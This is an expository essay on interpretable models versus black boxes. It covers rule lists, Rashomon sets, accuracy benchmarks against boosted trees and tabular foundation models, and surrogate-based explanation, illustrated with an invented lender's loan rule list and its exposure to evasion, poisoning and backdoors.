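# Inspectable models and black boxes: what simplicity costs in accuracy, and whether it protects against manipulation

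## Readable models, black boxes and the ways to manipulate them

Machine learning produces prediction rules by fitting them to past examples instead of having people write them by hand. A bank with records of old loans, each marked repaid or defaulted, can run a learning algorithm on them to get a *model*, a procedure that takes facts about a new applicant (the *features*, such as income or debt) and predicts whether the applicant will repay. Banks, hospitals and courts all use such models. Some are short enough to fit on an index card, but others consist of thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading the numbers why one applicant got a loan and another didn't.

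A *black box* is a model whose route from input to prediction a person cannot follow, because it is too large or because its parts have no readable meaning. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, is too large. A neural network is usually too large as well, and nobody can say what any single one of its weights stands for. An *inspectable model* is one whose own structure a person can read and trace. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be readable if the company published it. It is better to leave secrecy out of the definition, because publishing a neural network would not make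 it readable.

### A loan decision on an index card

Take an invented lender that decides with the following *rule list*, with money in thousands:

1. If income is under 30, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt exceeds 40% of income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if there were two or more late payments, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Applicant A earns 34, owes 15 and has one late payment. Rule 1 doesn't apply, since 34 is above 30. Rule 2 does, since a debt of 15 is 44% of 34, so the answer is "refuse" regardless of the late payment. A loan officer can work this out in her head and tell A what would have changed the answer. If A had owed 13.6, exactly 40% of income, rule 2 would not have applied, and A would have got the loan because one late payment is within rule 3's limit.

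The list looks like something a cautious banker made up over lunch, but algorithms can learn lists of this form from data. In the version that Rudin describes, the algorithm looks for the list that minimizes

(share of training examples the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. One such algorithm, CORELS, took under a minute on data from Broward County, Florida, to find a three-rule list for predicting arrest within two years. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors.

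Other inspectable models present similar information in different forms. A *decision tree* is a branching series of questions. The loan list is a lopsided tree, in which one answer to each question settles the decision and the other leads to the next question. A fuller tree could have different questions for high earners and low earners. A *points score* assigns small whole numbers to facts, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. If applicants get one point each for an income of at least 30, a debt of at most 40% of income and fewer than two late payments, a threshold of three gives exactly the same answers as the loan list. With a threshold of two, meeting any two of these conditions makes up for failing the third.

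A *sparse linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with most features getting a weight of zero. A *generalized additive model* replaces the weights with curves, one per feature, so an extra thousand of income might count for a lot at an income of 25 thousand and for almost nothing at 90 thousand. Each curve can be plotted, and the prediction comes from adding up their heights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), a survey of exact methods for training and checking models, notes that there is no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, only general agreement that models of these kinds are comprehensible when they are small.

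Even a small rule list can mislead a little. Suppose someone with an income of 60, a debt of 12 and two late payments is refused. The list gives three conditions as the reason, namely income of at least 30, debt of at most 40%, and two or more late payments. The first two are unnecessary, because anyone with two late payments is refused under one rule or another, whatever their income and debt. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that paths through decision trees can contain arbitrarily many such redundant conditions.

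### What people want them for

The most obvious demand comes from people affected by the decisions, such as someone denied a loan or bail who wants to know why. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people some protection against purely automated decisions with serious effects. But as Rudin noted in 2018, the "right to an explanation" that people read into such rules does not require a readable model, and it was unclear whether the explanation even had to be accurate.

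Finding errors is the more practical motive. Somebody has to type in the more than 130 factors that COMPAS uses. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries contain a typo, more than half of surveys will contain at least one (about 73% if the typos are independent). With three inputs, as in the loan list, the figure would be 3%, and the applicant could check the inputs. Errors in the model itself are also easier to catch when the model is readable. Rudin cites a neural network for reading x-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed in the image, which describes the x-ray machine, not the patient.

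Readable models are also easier to audit, whether by a regulator or by whoever has to act on the output. Anyone who reads the loan list can see that it leaves out, say, how long the applicant has held a job. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of data.

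### Explaining a black box is a different thing

Many organizations keep the black box and add an explanation, often by training a *surrogate*, an inspectable model that imitates the black box. Suppose the lender decides with a neural network, and an analyst fits the loan list to the network's decisions. If the two agree on 90 applicants out of 100, the surrogate has a *fidelity* of 90%. For the other ten applicants, the list gives a reason for a decision that the network did not make.

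Rudin objects that this can't be fully repaired. A surrogate with perfect fidelity could replace the network, so if someone still needs both, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate can also match the network's outputs but compute them differently. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. In that case, the linear model could track the scores closely and still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them.

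Adding an explanation to a black box also gives attackers another target. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes how changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make an explanation tool highlight the wrong features. The loan list has no separate explanation to attack, provided the lender actually decides with it.

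### Changing the input

*Evasion* means changing an input after training so that the model gives a wrong answer. Applicant A owes 15 but writes 13 on the form, which is 38% of income, so the model's answer changes to "approve". The loan officer's advice above comes from the same mathematical search for a small change that flips the answer, but following it reduces the actual debt rather than only the number on the form.

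The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In what it calls a "black-box attack", the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the model's answers, so a readable model can also be the target of a black-box attack.

The harm from evasion depends on the *attack budget*, the limit on how much the attacker may change. It differs greatly between a budget that lets the applicant change a single feature by any amount and one that lets the applicant change every number by up to 5%. Suppose the lender made the following five loans before it adopted the list, so it knows how they turned out. Suppose also that applicants cheat only to get approved.

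| Borrower | Income | Debt | Late payments | Outcome | Answer from the list | Approval by changing one feature? | Approval by changing all by up to 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 15 (44%) | 1 | defaulted | refuse | yes | yes |
| B | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 | defaulted | refuse | yes | no |
| C | 20 | 4 (20%) | 3 | defaulted | refuse | no | no |
| D | 60 | 12 (20%) | 0 | repaid | approve | no need | no need |
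| E | 42 | 8 (19%) | 1 | defaulted | approve | no need | no need |

*Clean accuracy* is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs. The list is right about everyone but E, so its clean accuracy is 80%. *Adversarial accuracy* is the share of correct answers when the attacker may alter inputs within the budget. With one free feature, A and B both get through by understating their debts, so the list is right only about C and D, and its adversarial accuracy is 40%. With the 5% budget, A can report a debt of 14.25 and an income of 35.7, which brings the debt-to-income ratio just under 40%, though neither change would be enough alone. B can lower the ratio only from 60% to 54%, so the adversarial accuracy is 60%. An adversarial accuracy figure can't be interpreted without knowing the budget.

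We can prove that no single change would alter the prediction for borrower C. If C changes only the income, the three late payments remain, so rule 3 applies if no earlier rule does. If C changes only the debt or only the late payments, the income is still 20, so rule 1 applies. A proof that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction is called a *certificate*.

Researchers set such budgets to make measurement possible, but real attackers don't keep to them. NIST reports a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 evasive inputs among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used the optimization methods common in the research literature.

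### Changing the training data

*Poisoning* means changing the training data so that the learned model performs worse overall or makes errors the attacker chose. Say the lender relearns its list every year, and someone with access to the records adds fictional borrowers who earned between 25 and 30 and all repaid. The next list may begin with "if income is under 25, refuse". An attacker who can't add records might switch the outcome on existing ones from "defaulted" to "repaid", which NIST calls label flipping. According to NIST, poisoning that degrades a model overall can usually be detected from ordinary performance figures. It is notoriously hard to defend against poisoning aimed at a few cases.

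A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in training and that changes the prediction when a chosen trigger appears in the input. In the loan example, the attacker adds fictional borrowers who all have a debt of exactly 7,777, otherwise terrible records, and a label saying they repaid. The learned list may then open with a new rule: if debt is exactly 7,777, approve. Anyone who knows the number can write it on the form. The attacker must therefore influence both the training data and the later input. According to NIST, no other kind of attack requires both. The first published backdoor, from 2017, used a small patch in the corner of images as its trigger. In the loan list, the penalty for each rule makes the attack slightly harder. With λ at 0.01, the extra rule is worth adding only if the planted records make up at least 1% of the file.

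### Equally accurate models with different weaknesses

For most data sets, many models perform about equally well. The *Rashomon set* is all models of a given kind whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman popularized the idea in 2001, and Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac, who commented on Breiman's article, had already encountered it in his work. As *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts, Hoadley found that models using from 27 to 36 characteristics of a borrower did equally well on the test sample.

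Suppose the loan list is the best of its kind on the lender's full records, at 82%, and that dropping the late-payments rule brings it down to 80.5%. With a tolerance of two points, both lists are in the Rashomon set. On the five borrowers in the table they give identical answers. But under the shorter list borrower C can get approved by reporting an income of 30, since nothing is left to catch the late payments. Adversarial accuracy with one free feature falls from 40% to 20%. The simpler model is easier to read, almost as accurate, and easier to fool. (One can construct toy cases that go the other way.)

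### Three claims about readable models and manipulation

People who recommend inspectable models on grounds of security tend to have one of three things in mind, and often don't say which.

One claim is that readable models are harder to fool. Garouani and colleagues list robustness as a distinctive advantage of interpretability, but only as one word in parentheses. NIST asserts nearly the reverse, that explainability and adversarial robustness trade off against each other, in one sentence with two references. Neither settles the question, which would require comparing the adversarial accuracy of a readable model and a black box on the same data and under the same attack budget. Past attacks give no reason to assume the readable model would do better. By NIST's account, researchers were fooling linear spam filters in 2004, nine years before the well-known attacks on image-recognition networks.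 It is more plausible that some readable models are robust. *Falling Trees* (2026), a paper on readable risk models, cites work finding that Rashomon sets contain models that do well on robustness. A lender who looks for a robust readable model may therefore find one that gives up little accuracy, though the model it already uses may not be robust.

Another claim is that the weaknesses of readable models are easier to measure, which could be true even if those weaknesses are severe. The 40% in the loan example is a poor score, but it is exact and took only a few lines of arithmetic to calculate. For a large neural network, the usual procedure is to try a number of attacks and count how many succeed. Vidal and Ferry stress that failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, so the resulting figure is only an upper limit on adversarial accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower it.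 NIST cites one research team that broke 13 published defenses with stronger attacks. Some methods do give proofs for neural networks, but Vidal and Ferry see a large gap between the networks these methods can fully verify and the ones that companies deploy.

The remaining claim is that people notice when someone has tampered with a model they can read. This is a claim about human attention, so testing it requires experiments in which people look at altered models, not mathematics about rule lists. The loan list suggests that the answer will depend on the alteration. A line approving anyone with a debt of exactly 7,777 should look suspicious to anyone who reads the list. An income threshold lowered from 30 to 25 looks like an ordinary business decision, and a loan officer who never saw the old list has nothing to compare it with.

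## How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Researchers have disagreed for 25 years about how much accuracy a readable model, such as a lender's rule list, gives up. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", Breiman (2001) described a "conflict between simplicity and accuracy" and sided with accuracy. Rudin denied in 2018 that there is any general conflict, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, like income or the number of late payments.

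Breiman was criticizing the practice, then standard in statistics, of assuming a form for the process behind the data (say, that the odds of default depend on a weighted sum of income and debt) and then drawing conclusions from the fitted weights. He thought trust in a model should depend on how well it predicts new cases, and by that test complicated methods were doing better. His own random forests predicted better than single decision trees, though nobody can read a forest. He also thought one could learn useful things from a black box without reading it, for example by scrambling one feature and measuring how much worse the predictions become. And he used the Rashomon effect to argue against simple statistical models. If several quite different models fit the data equally well, a statistician can't learn which process produced the data by reading one of them.

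Rudin argues that whoever designed the columns of a loan file has already picked out much of the information that a neural network would have to extract from raw data, leaving less for a complicated model to discover. An analyst who can read a model can also find and fix mistakes in the data, which makes the next version more accurate. The usual example is a pneumonia-risk model in which asthma appeared to protect patients. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, she adds that the simple models that seem much less accurate are typically linear models or decision trees that nobody has optimized. Searching for better ones takes far less time now than it did on the computers Breiman had.

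Breiman and Rudin disagree partly about which simple models to compare with complicated ones. Breiman used the ones people actually fitted, whereas Rudin cares about the best one that exists, even if finding it takes a long search. Both could be right if good simple models exist and ordinary algorithms miss them.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin also turns the Rashomon effect around. If very many models are nearly as good as the best one, perhaps one of them is simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), gave this idea a mathematical form. They define the Rashomon set as

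R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the class of models considered, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data (for instance, its share of wrong answers), f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. In the loan example, L(f*) was 0.18 and θ was 0.02, so the set contains every list with an error of at most 0.20.

The argument begins with noise. Suppose that the features would settle who repays, except that luck (an illness, an inheritance) reverses the outcome for a share ρ of borrowers. A model that would be wrong about a share e of borrowers in a world without luck is now wrong about

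e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

of them. Take a perfect model and one that would be wrong about 5% of borrowers. If luck reverses 30% of outcomes, the errors are 30% and 32%. A gap of five points has shrunk to two, so with a tolerance of two points the worse model just gets into the Rashomon set. In general, a tolerance of θ on the noisy outcomes lets in every model that a tolerance of θ/(1 − 2ρ) would let in without noise. This calculation holds on average and for one simple kind of noise. Semenova and colleagues claim only that larger Rashomon sets might occur when outcomes or features are noisy.

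(The two models in this example still disagree about one borrower in twenty. Noise makes their accuracy similar, but it doesn't make their decisions the same, which matters if you are the twentieth borrower.)

A larger set is more likely to contain a simple model. Semenova and colleagues measure the set's size by the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of all models in F that belong to the set. Suppose F includes a million short rule lists and many more complicated models, and the ratio is one in ten million. If the short lists were a random sample of F, the chance that at least one of them is in the set would be about 10%. If noise made the set twenty times larger, the chance would rise to 86%.

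Short lists aren't a random sample, so the actual proof needs another assumption, taken from approximation theory. Roughly, it is that every model in the large class has a simple model close to it, meaning that their predictions differ only a little. If the Rashomon set extends far enough around some good model, it must then include the simple model close to it. When the assumption holds, the simple model should also do well on new data, because a small class offers fewer chances to fit the training data by luck. Whether it holds depends on the problem. A short list of rules about income and debt may come close to a complicated model of loan default, but there is no reason to think that a short list of rules about pixels comes close to a network that recognizes faces.

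Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick check before searching for a simple model, which is to run several different algorithms on the data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and the search may be worthwhile. The search can take a lot of computation, since finding the best sparse model is generally NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The check is only a hint, because the algorithms could also perform equally well if they all miss the same pattern.

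For small decision trees, a computer can now list every tree that scores close to the best one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, score a tree by its share of errors plus a penalty λ for each leaf (endpoint), and set the tolerance as a percentage of the best score. On the COMPAS data, with λ at 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, the set contains about a trillion trees. This tolerance is fairly generous. If the best score were 0.36, every tree scoring up to 0.414 would count.

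The trillion trees are nearly as good as the best *small tree*, because F here contains only small trees. A forest might still beat all of them by ten points. The size of a Rashomon set within a readable class shows how much freedom the lender has in choosing among readable models. To find out how much accuracy the whole class gives up, someone has to test it against black boxes.

### Additive models against boosted trees

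The strongest black box for tabular data has long been an ensemble of *boosted trees*. The algorithm fits a small tree, fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular versions. The most accurate readable model is usually the *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM), a generalized additive model that learns its curves by boosting. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, to capture, for example, that debt matters more at low incomes. A person can inspect each of these terms as a heat map.

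Many comparisons report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

By this measure, EBMs are about level with boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) gives averages over 40 data sets of 0.9188 for EBM, 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. On the 24 real-world data sets among them, LightGBM leads with 0.9094, and EBM and XGBoost are practically tied at about 0.908. These differences are too small to matter for most purposes. Out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, a model with an AUC of 0.9188 puts 81 in the wrong order, and one with 0.9168 puts 83. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) has EBM clearly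 ahead, at 0.853 against 0.838 for XGBoost, but it uses only 12 data sets, so a lead of 0.18 on a single one would produce the whole difference. Both papers introduce readable methods of their own that scored lower than EBM, which makes their results for EBM somewhat more credible.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* introduces two models that score 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points below the strong baselines but have 14 to 28 times fewer parts for a reader to take in. So even where an additive model gives up no accuracy, making it short may lower its AUC by about a point. Length matters because a person can read any one curve of an EBM with sixty curves but will have trouble keeping the other fifty-nine in mind.

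### Black boxes have improved as well

Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate black boxes for tabular data. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network that its developers have trained on many tables. Given the labeled rows of a new table and a row to predict, it makes a prediction without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares two such models with boosted trees and readable models on four benchmark collections. The table below shows the average accuracies of TabICLv2, the better of the two foundation models, and three other models. The last row averages the collections, weighted by their number of data sets.

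| Collection (data sets) | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |
| All (386) | 84.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 76.0% |

EBM is 1.1 points behind CatBoost, which fits the near-ties above reasonably well. It is 3.5 points behind TabICLv2, and logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, is 8.5 points behind. Rudin wrote in 2018 that readable models match black boxes on structured data, and she was comparing them with forests, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. Her claim has held up well for additive models against those black boxes, but it looks weaker against foundation models.

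There are reasons to be cautious about the 3.5-point gap. Eisenberg and colleagues gave every method at most 1,600 rows to learn from, which probably favors a pretrained model. A bank with a million old loans is in a different position. They were also testing their own method. And accuracy varies so much between data sets that the average gap is a poor guide to any particular one.

The gap is wider when the model predicts a quantity (*regression*) rather than a category (*classification*). On 119 regression data sets, Eisenberg and colleagues measured the typical error as a fraction of the natural spread of the target, so always guessing the average scores about 1. The foundation model TabICLv2 had an error of 0.479, CatBoost 0.537, EBM 0.601 and a linear model 0.702. EBM's error is about a quarter larger than TabICLv2's. A small error in an applicant's estimated risk changes a yes-or-no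 lending decision only if it moves the applicant across the threshold, but any error makes an interest rate based on that estimate too high or too low.

The method that Eisenberg and colleagues propose scores only 1.1 points below TabICLv2 in classification. For each applicant, it fits a new linear rule to the foundation model's predictions, giving the most weight to similar people. The applicant can see the exact weights that produced the score. But the foundation model determines who counts as similar, so even a feature with a weight of zero can affect the result, as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A person can therefore read only the last step of the method.

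### Choosing among readable models

The choice of readable model can matter more than the choice between a readable model and a black box. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of readable models so far, testing nine regression methods on 137 data sets and seven classification methods on 79. They kept the models small where they could, for example by limiting ordinary decision trees to six questions in a row. They included no black boxes, so their results show only how much accuracy is lost by choosing one kind of readable model over another, not how much is lost by requiring a readable model at all.

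For regression, EBM came first. *Symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, and linear models came near the bottom. For classification, EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes did badly, and the methods in between overlapped. Billa and colleagues used properties of the data (size, number of features, how far the classes overlap) to try to predict which classifier would do best. Their predictions were hardly better than chance, so the lender will have to try several models.

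Billa and colleagues' results bear on Rudin's complaint about unoptimized trees, because their comparison included GOSDT, an algorithm Rudin helped develop. GOSDT searches for the provably best small tree, while the ordinary algorithm picks one question at a time and doesn't revise earlier choices. The optimized trees were much smaller than the ordinary ones but slightly less accurate. At least on these data sets, optimization made trees easier to read without improving their predictions, so the ordinary algorithm's limited search probably doesn't explain most of the gap Breiman saw between trees and forests.

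GOSDT also took about a hundred times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax", and they find that the more flexible readable methods take ten to a hundred times as long to train as simple ones. They allowed each final model at most five minutes on one processor core, which is negligible for a bank that refits its model once a year but would matter to someone who refits every few seconds.

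They also tested the methods under *distribution shift*, when new cases differ systematically from the training data. For regression, they removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from training (the most expensive houses, say) and tested on that quarter. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. EBM, symbolic regression and an additive neural network remained the best regression methods. Decision trees dropped in the ranking, as did a linear model with many added polynomial terms, while a sparse linear model held up comparatively well. In classification, the rankings overlapped too much to separate the methods. People sometimes recommend simple models because they expect them to cope better with changing conditions. The regression results only partly support this, since the flexible EBM stayed among the best and the readable decision tree fell.

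Symbolic regression did very well on small data sets but lost ground as the data sets grew. Billa and colleagues gave it more time on some of them, which didn't help. The formulas stayed short however much data there was, and the researchers suspect that the rule for choosing a formula penalizes length too heavily. Roughly the same result should be expected from simple models in general. A subtle pattern that nobody can tell from an accident in 200 rows is visible in 200,000, so a model too simple to include it loses accuracy only on the larger data set.

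### Where the gap is still large

Averages hide the cases where a readable model fails completely. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tests several models on seven data sets, five of which are shown here. The scores are *macro F1*. A model's F1 for a class combines the share of its predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's actual cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

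| Data set | XGBoost | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (who has a high income) | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Credit (1,000 loans) | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| Car (ratings of cars) | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 |
| Covertype (type of forest) | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
| Gesture (phases of hand movement) | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |

On income and credit, the better readable model loses at most three points. The noise argument predicts a small gap here, because much of what decides whether someone repays a loan is not in the data. On forest type and hand gestures, logistic regression's scores are less than half of XGBoost's or barely more than half. The noise argument explains the forest result well enough, since XGBoost's score shows that the features nearly determine the answer. It doesn't explain the gesture result, where even XGBoost scores only 0.638 and the tree is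 still 19 points behind.

On the car data, accuracy depends heavily on which kind of simple model is used. A tree gets within about four points of XGBoost, while logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum, is nearly useless, presumably because the rating depends on how the properties combine and not on a separate contribution from each. An analyst who had tried only logistic regression would have concluded that this problem needs a black box. The tree's 0.844 on Covertype deserves some suspicion, because that data set has more than half a million rows and a tree that fits them well can easily have thousands of leaves, which would make it a black box by any sensible definition.

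Elhadri and colleagues propose a neural network whose internal features they describe with short rules. It scores 0.878 on Covertype and 0.634 on Gesture, close to an ordinary network. But to follow one decision on Covertype, a person has to go through an average of 115 active features, and the rules don't fully describe them.

Rudin's claim about structured data was not meant to cover photographs or sound, where a single pixel or audio sample means nothing by itself. For this kind of data, researchers build readable parts into neural networks, and some of these concept and prototype networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

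### What the lost accuracy buys

All of this assumes that a model's form determines how readable it is. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious, and gives the lack of an objective measure of interpretability as one reason. Billa and colleagues count a tree's nodes (its questions and endpoints) and a linear model's nonzero weights. These counts allow comparisons between two trees or two linear models, but they can't show whether a tree with eleven nodes is easier to understand than a curve.

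In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) gave people tasks that directly tested how well they understood models for public-policy problems. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. But people did not understand the readable models better than the black boxes, which weakens the reason for wanting readable models. They suggest that readable models can themselves be hard to understand, and that more information about a model sometimes confuses people and makes them do worse.

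Black boxes have changed since 2022, but there is no obvious reason to think the finding is out of date, because the people trying to understand them haven't changed. However, the finding is about users who have to make sense of a model during a test. An auditor with a week can trace every path through a small tree and check each against the law, which no amount of time would let her do with a forest. Lenders who give up a point of accuracy for a readable model should be clear about whether they want applicants to understand it or auditors to be able to trace it, since the evidence that it helps applicants is weak.

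### Readable language models

Rule lists can't generate prose, so people who want a readable language model have to start with a neural network and simplify its wiring. In a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, each neuron normally connects to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then took simple, hand-designed tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the network that the task did not need. The remaining parts, called the *circuit* for that task, often included neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, with a few connections between them that a person could understand.

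Researchers can test whether a circuit performs a task by fixing the activity of some neurons at their average value. The circuit is necessary if the model fails at the task when the circuit's neurons are fixed, and sufficient if the model still succeeds when all the other neurons are fixed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, the circuits pass both tests.

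The loss in capability depends on how sparse the weights are and how large the model is, so there is no single percentage. Sparser models have simpler circuits but perform worse. Making a model larger while keeping it sparse allows smaller circuits at the same level of performance, or better performance with circuits of the same size. But Gao and colleagues report that it is hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had 124 million weights, and people now use models that are thousands of times larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit in 2026, and adds that sparse training takes substantially more computation than ordinary training.

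A readable language model therefore gives up far more than the one or two points of accuracy that a lender might lose. Choosing one means going back to models smaller than those of 2019. Progress since then has been in how much of these small models people can read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) moves from circuits to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary transformers. Even so, nobody could read millions of weights one by one, and a circuit for one hand-made task covers only a tiny part of what the model does. Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results on adapting their method to explain existing ordinary transformers, which would let people keep using the more capable black box with a readable model beside it.

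## Using a readable model to explain or replace a black box

A bank that has trained a surrogate for its neural network can keep using the network to make decisions and read the surrogate to find out how the network makes them, or it can replace the network with the surrogate. A surrogate used for explanation should reproduce even the network's mistakes, since the analyst wants to find them. If the surrogate replaces the network, it should avoid those mistakes, and the bank should judge it by how well it predicts who repays.

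An explanation can cover the whole model or one prediction at a time. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, point out that someone who relies on explanations of single predictions has to check each explanation. A surrogate for the whole model needs checking only once, but it is harder to make, because a small model can imitate a complicated one more easily for a few similar applicants than for all of them.

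### Surrogates for the whole model

The analyst collects inputs, runs the black box on them, and trains a tree, a rule list or an additive model on its outputs as if they were the true outcomes. She then measures the new model's fidelity to the black box on inputs she kept out of training.

She can make up new applicants and get the black box's answer for each, whereas someone who learns a tree from old loans can't produce more repaid and defaulted loans on demand. The extra data helps because a tree divides its data with every question. If a file of 400 borrowers splits evenly each time, each branch has only 25 after four questions, which is very little data for choosing the fifth.

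Craven and Shavlik (1996) exploited this in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, considers at least 1,000 examples before it adds a question. Where the real examples run out, it makes up more that fit the answers so far (income above 30, say, and debt above 40%) and runs the network on them. It always expands the endpoint of the tree with the highest value of

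(share of inputs that reach the endpoint) × (1 − fidelity at the endpoint).

Suppose 40% of applicants reach one endpoint, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees 70% of the time. Multiplying each group's share by its rate of disagreement gives 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN adds the next question to the smaller group. A question may take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which amounts to a small points score inside the tree. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) includes a related method, DecText, which cuts back a finished tree in search of a smaller one with higher fidelity.

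TREPAN draws each feature of its made-up applicants separately, so it can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The tree may then use some of its 15 questions to imitate the network's answers about applicants who couldn't exist. Bastani and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting clusters to the training data. Their algorithm picks a cluster at random and draws the features from it, so young applicants mostly get short careers.

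Bastani and colleagues also draw inputs more efficiently than an older method, which generates inputs and throws away those that don't reach the endpoint in question. If one input in a thousand reaches it, getting 1,000 useful inputs that way takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues instead calculate the distribution of the inputs that do reach the endpoint and draw from it directly. They prove that as the number of draws grows, the tree converges to the one their procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantee covers random variation but not fidelity, because a tree of fixed size can imitate a complicated network badly however many inputs are drawn.

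The new trees imitated the black box better than CART, a standard tree algorithm, in all 12 comparisons. Measured by F1 score, with the random forest's answers counted as the truth, the improvement was slight on breast cancer data (0.957 against 0.945) and larger on prostate cancer data (0.900 against 0.818). With 20,000 draws, two runs on the same forest produced trees that matched in 67% of their nodes on average, compared with 25% for the older method. An analyst who runs the new method twice therefore gets two explanations that differ in about a third of their nodes on average, and both may imitate the black box closely.

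Their most convincing result is an error they found in a random forest by extracting a tree from it. The forest predicted diabetes from patients' records, and the tree had 31 nodes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk for anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician told them that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that the patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to lower their risk. The data fit this explanation, since patients in that group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that followed the forest's predictions would withdraw preventive care from people who stay healthy because of it. The usual ranking of features by overall influence didn't reveal the pattern, because none of these diagnoses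 was among the top 40.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be inaccurate. The same forest had an F1 score of only 0.24 against the true diagnoses, so a surrogate that matched all of the forest's predictions would have scored 0.24 too.

Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students who knew machine learning questions about the tree and a shorter rule list that imitated the same forest. The students did better with the tree. One question required seeing that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree. In a rule list, each rule applies only if no earlier rule does, which is easy to forget in the middle of a long list.

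### What fidelity guarantees

If a surrogate and a black box give the same answer about an applicant, they are both right or both wrong. Their error rates can therefore differ only because of the applicants on whom they disagree:

|error of surrogate − error of black box| ≤ share of inputs on which they disagree.

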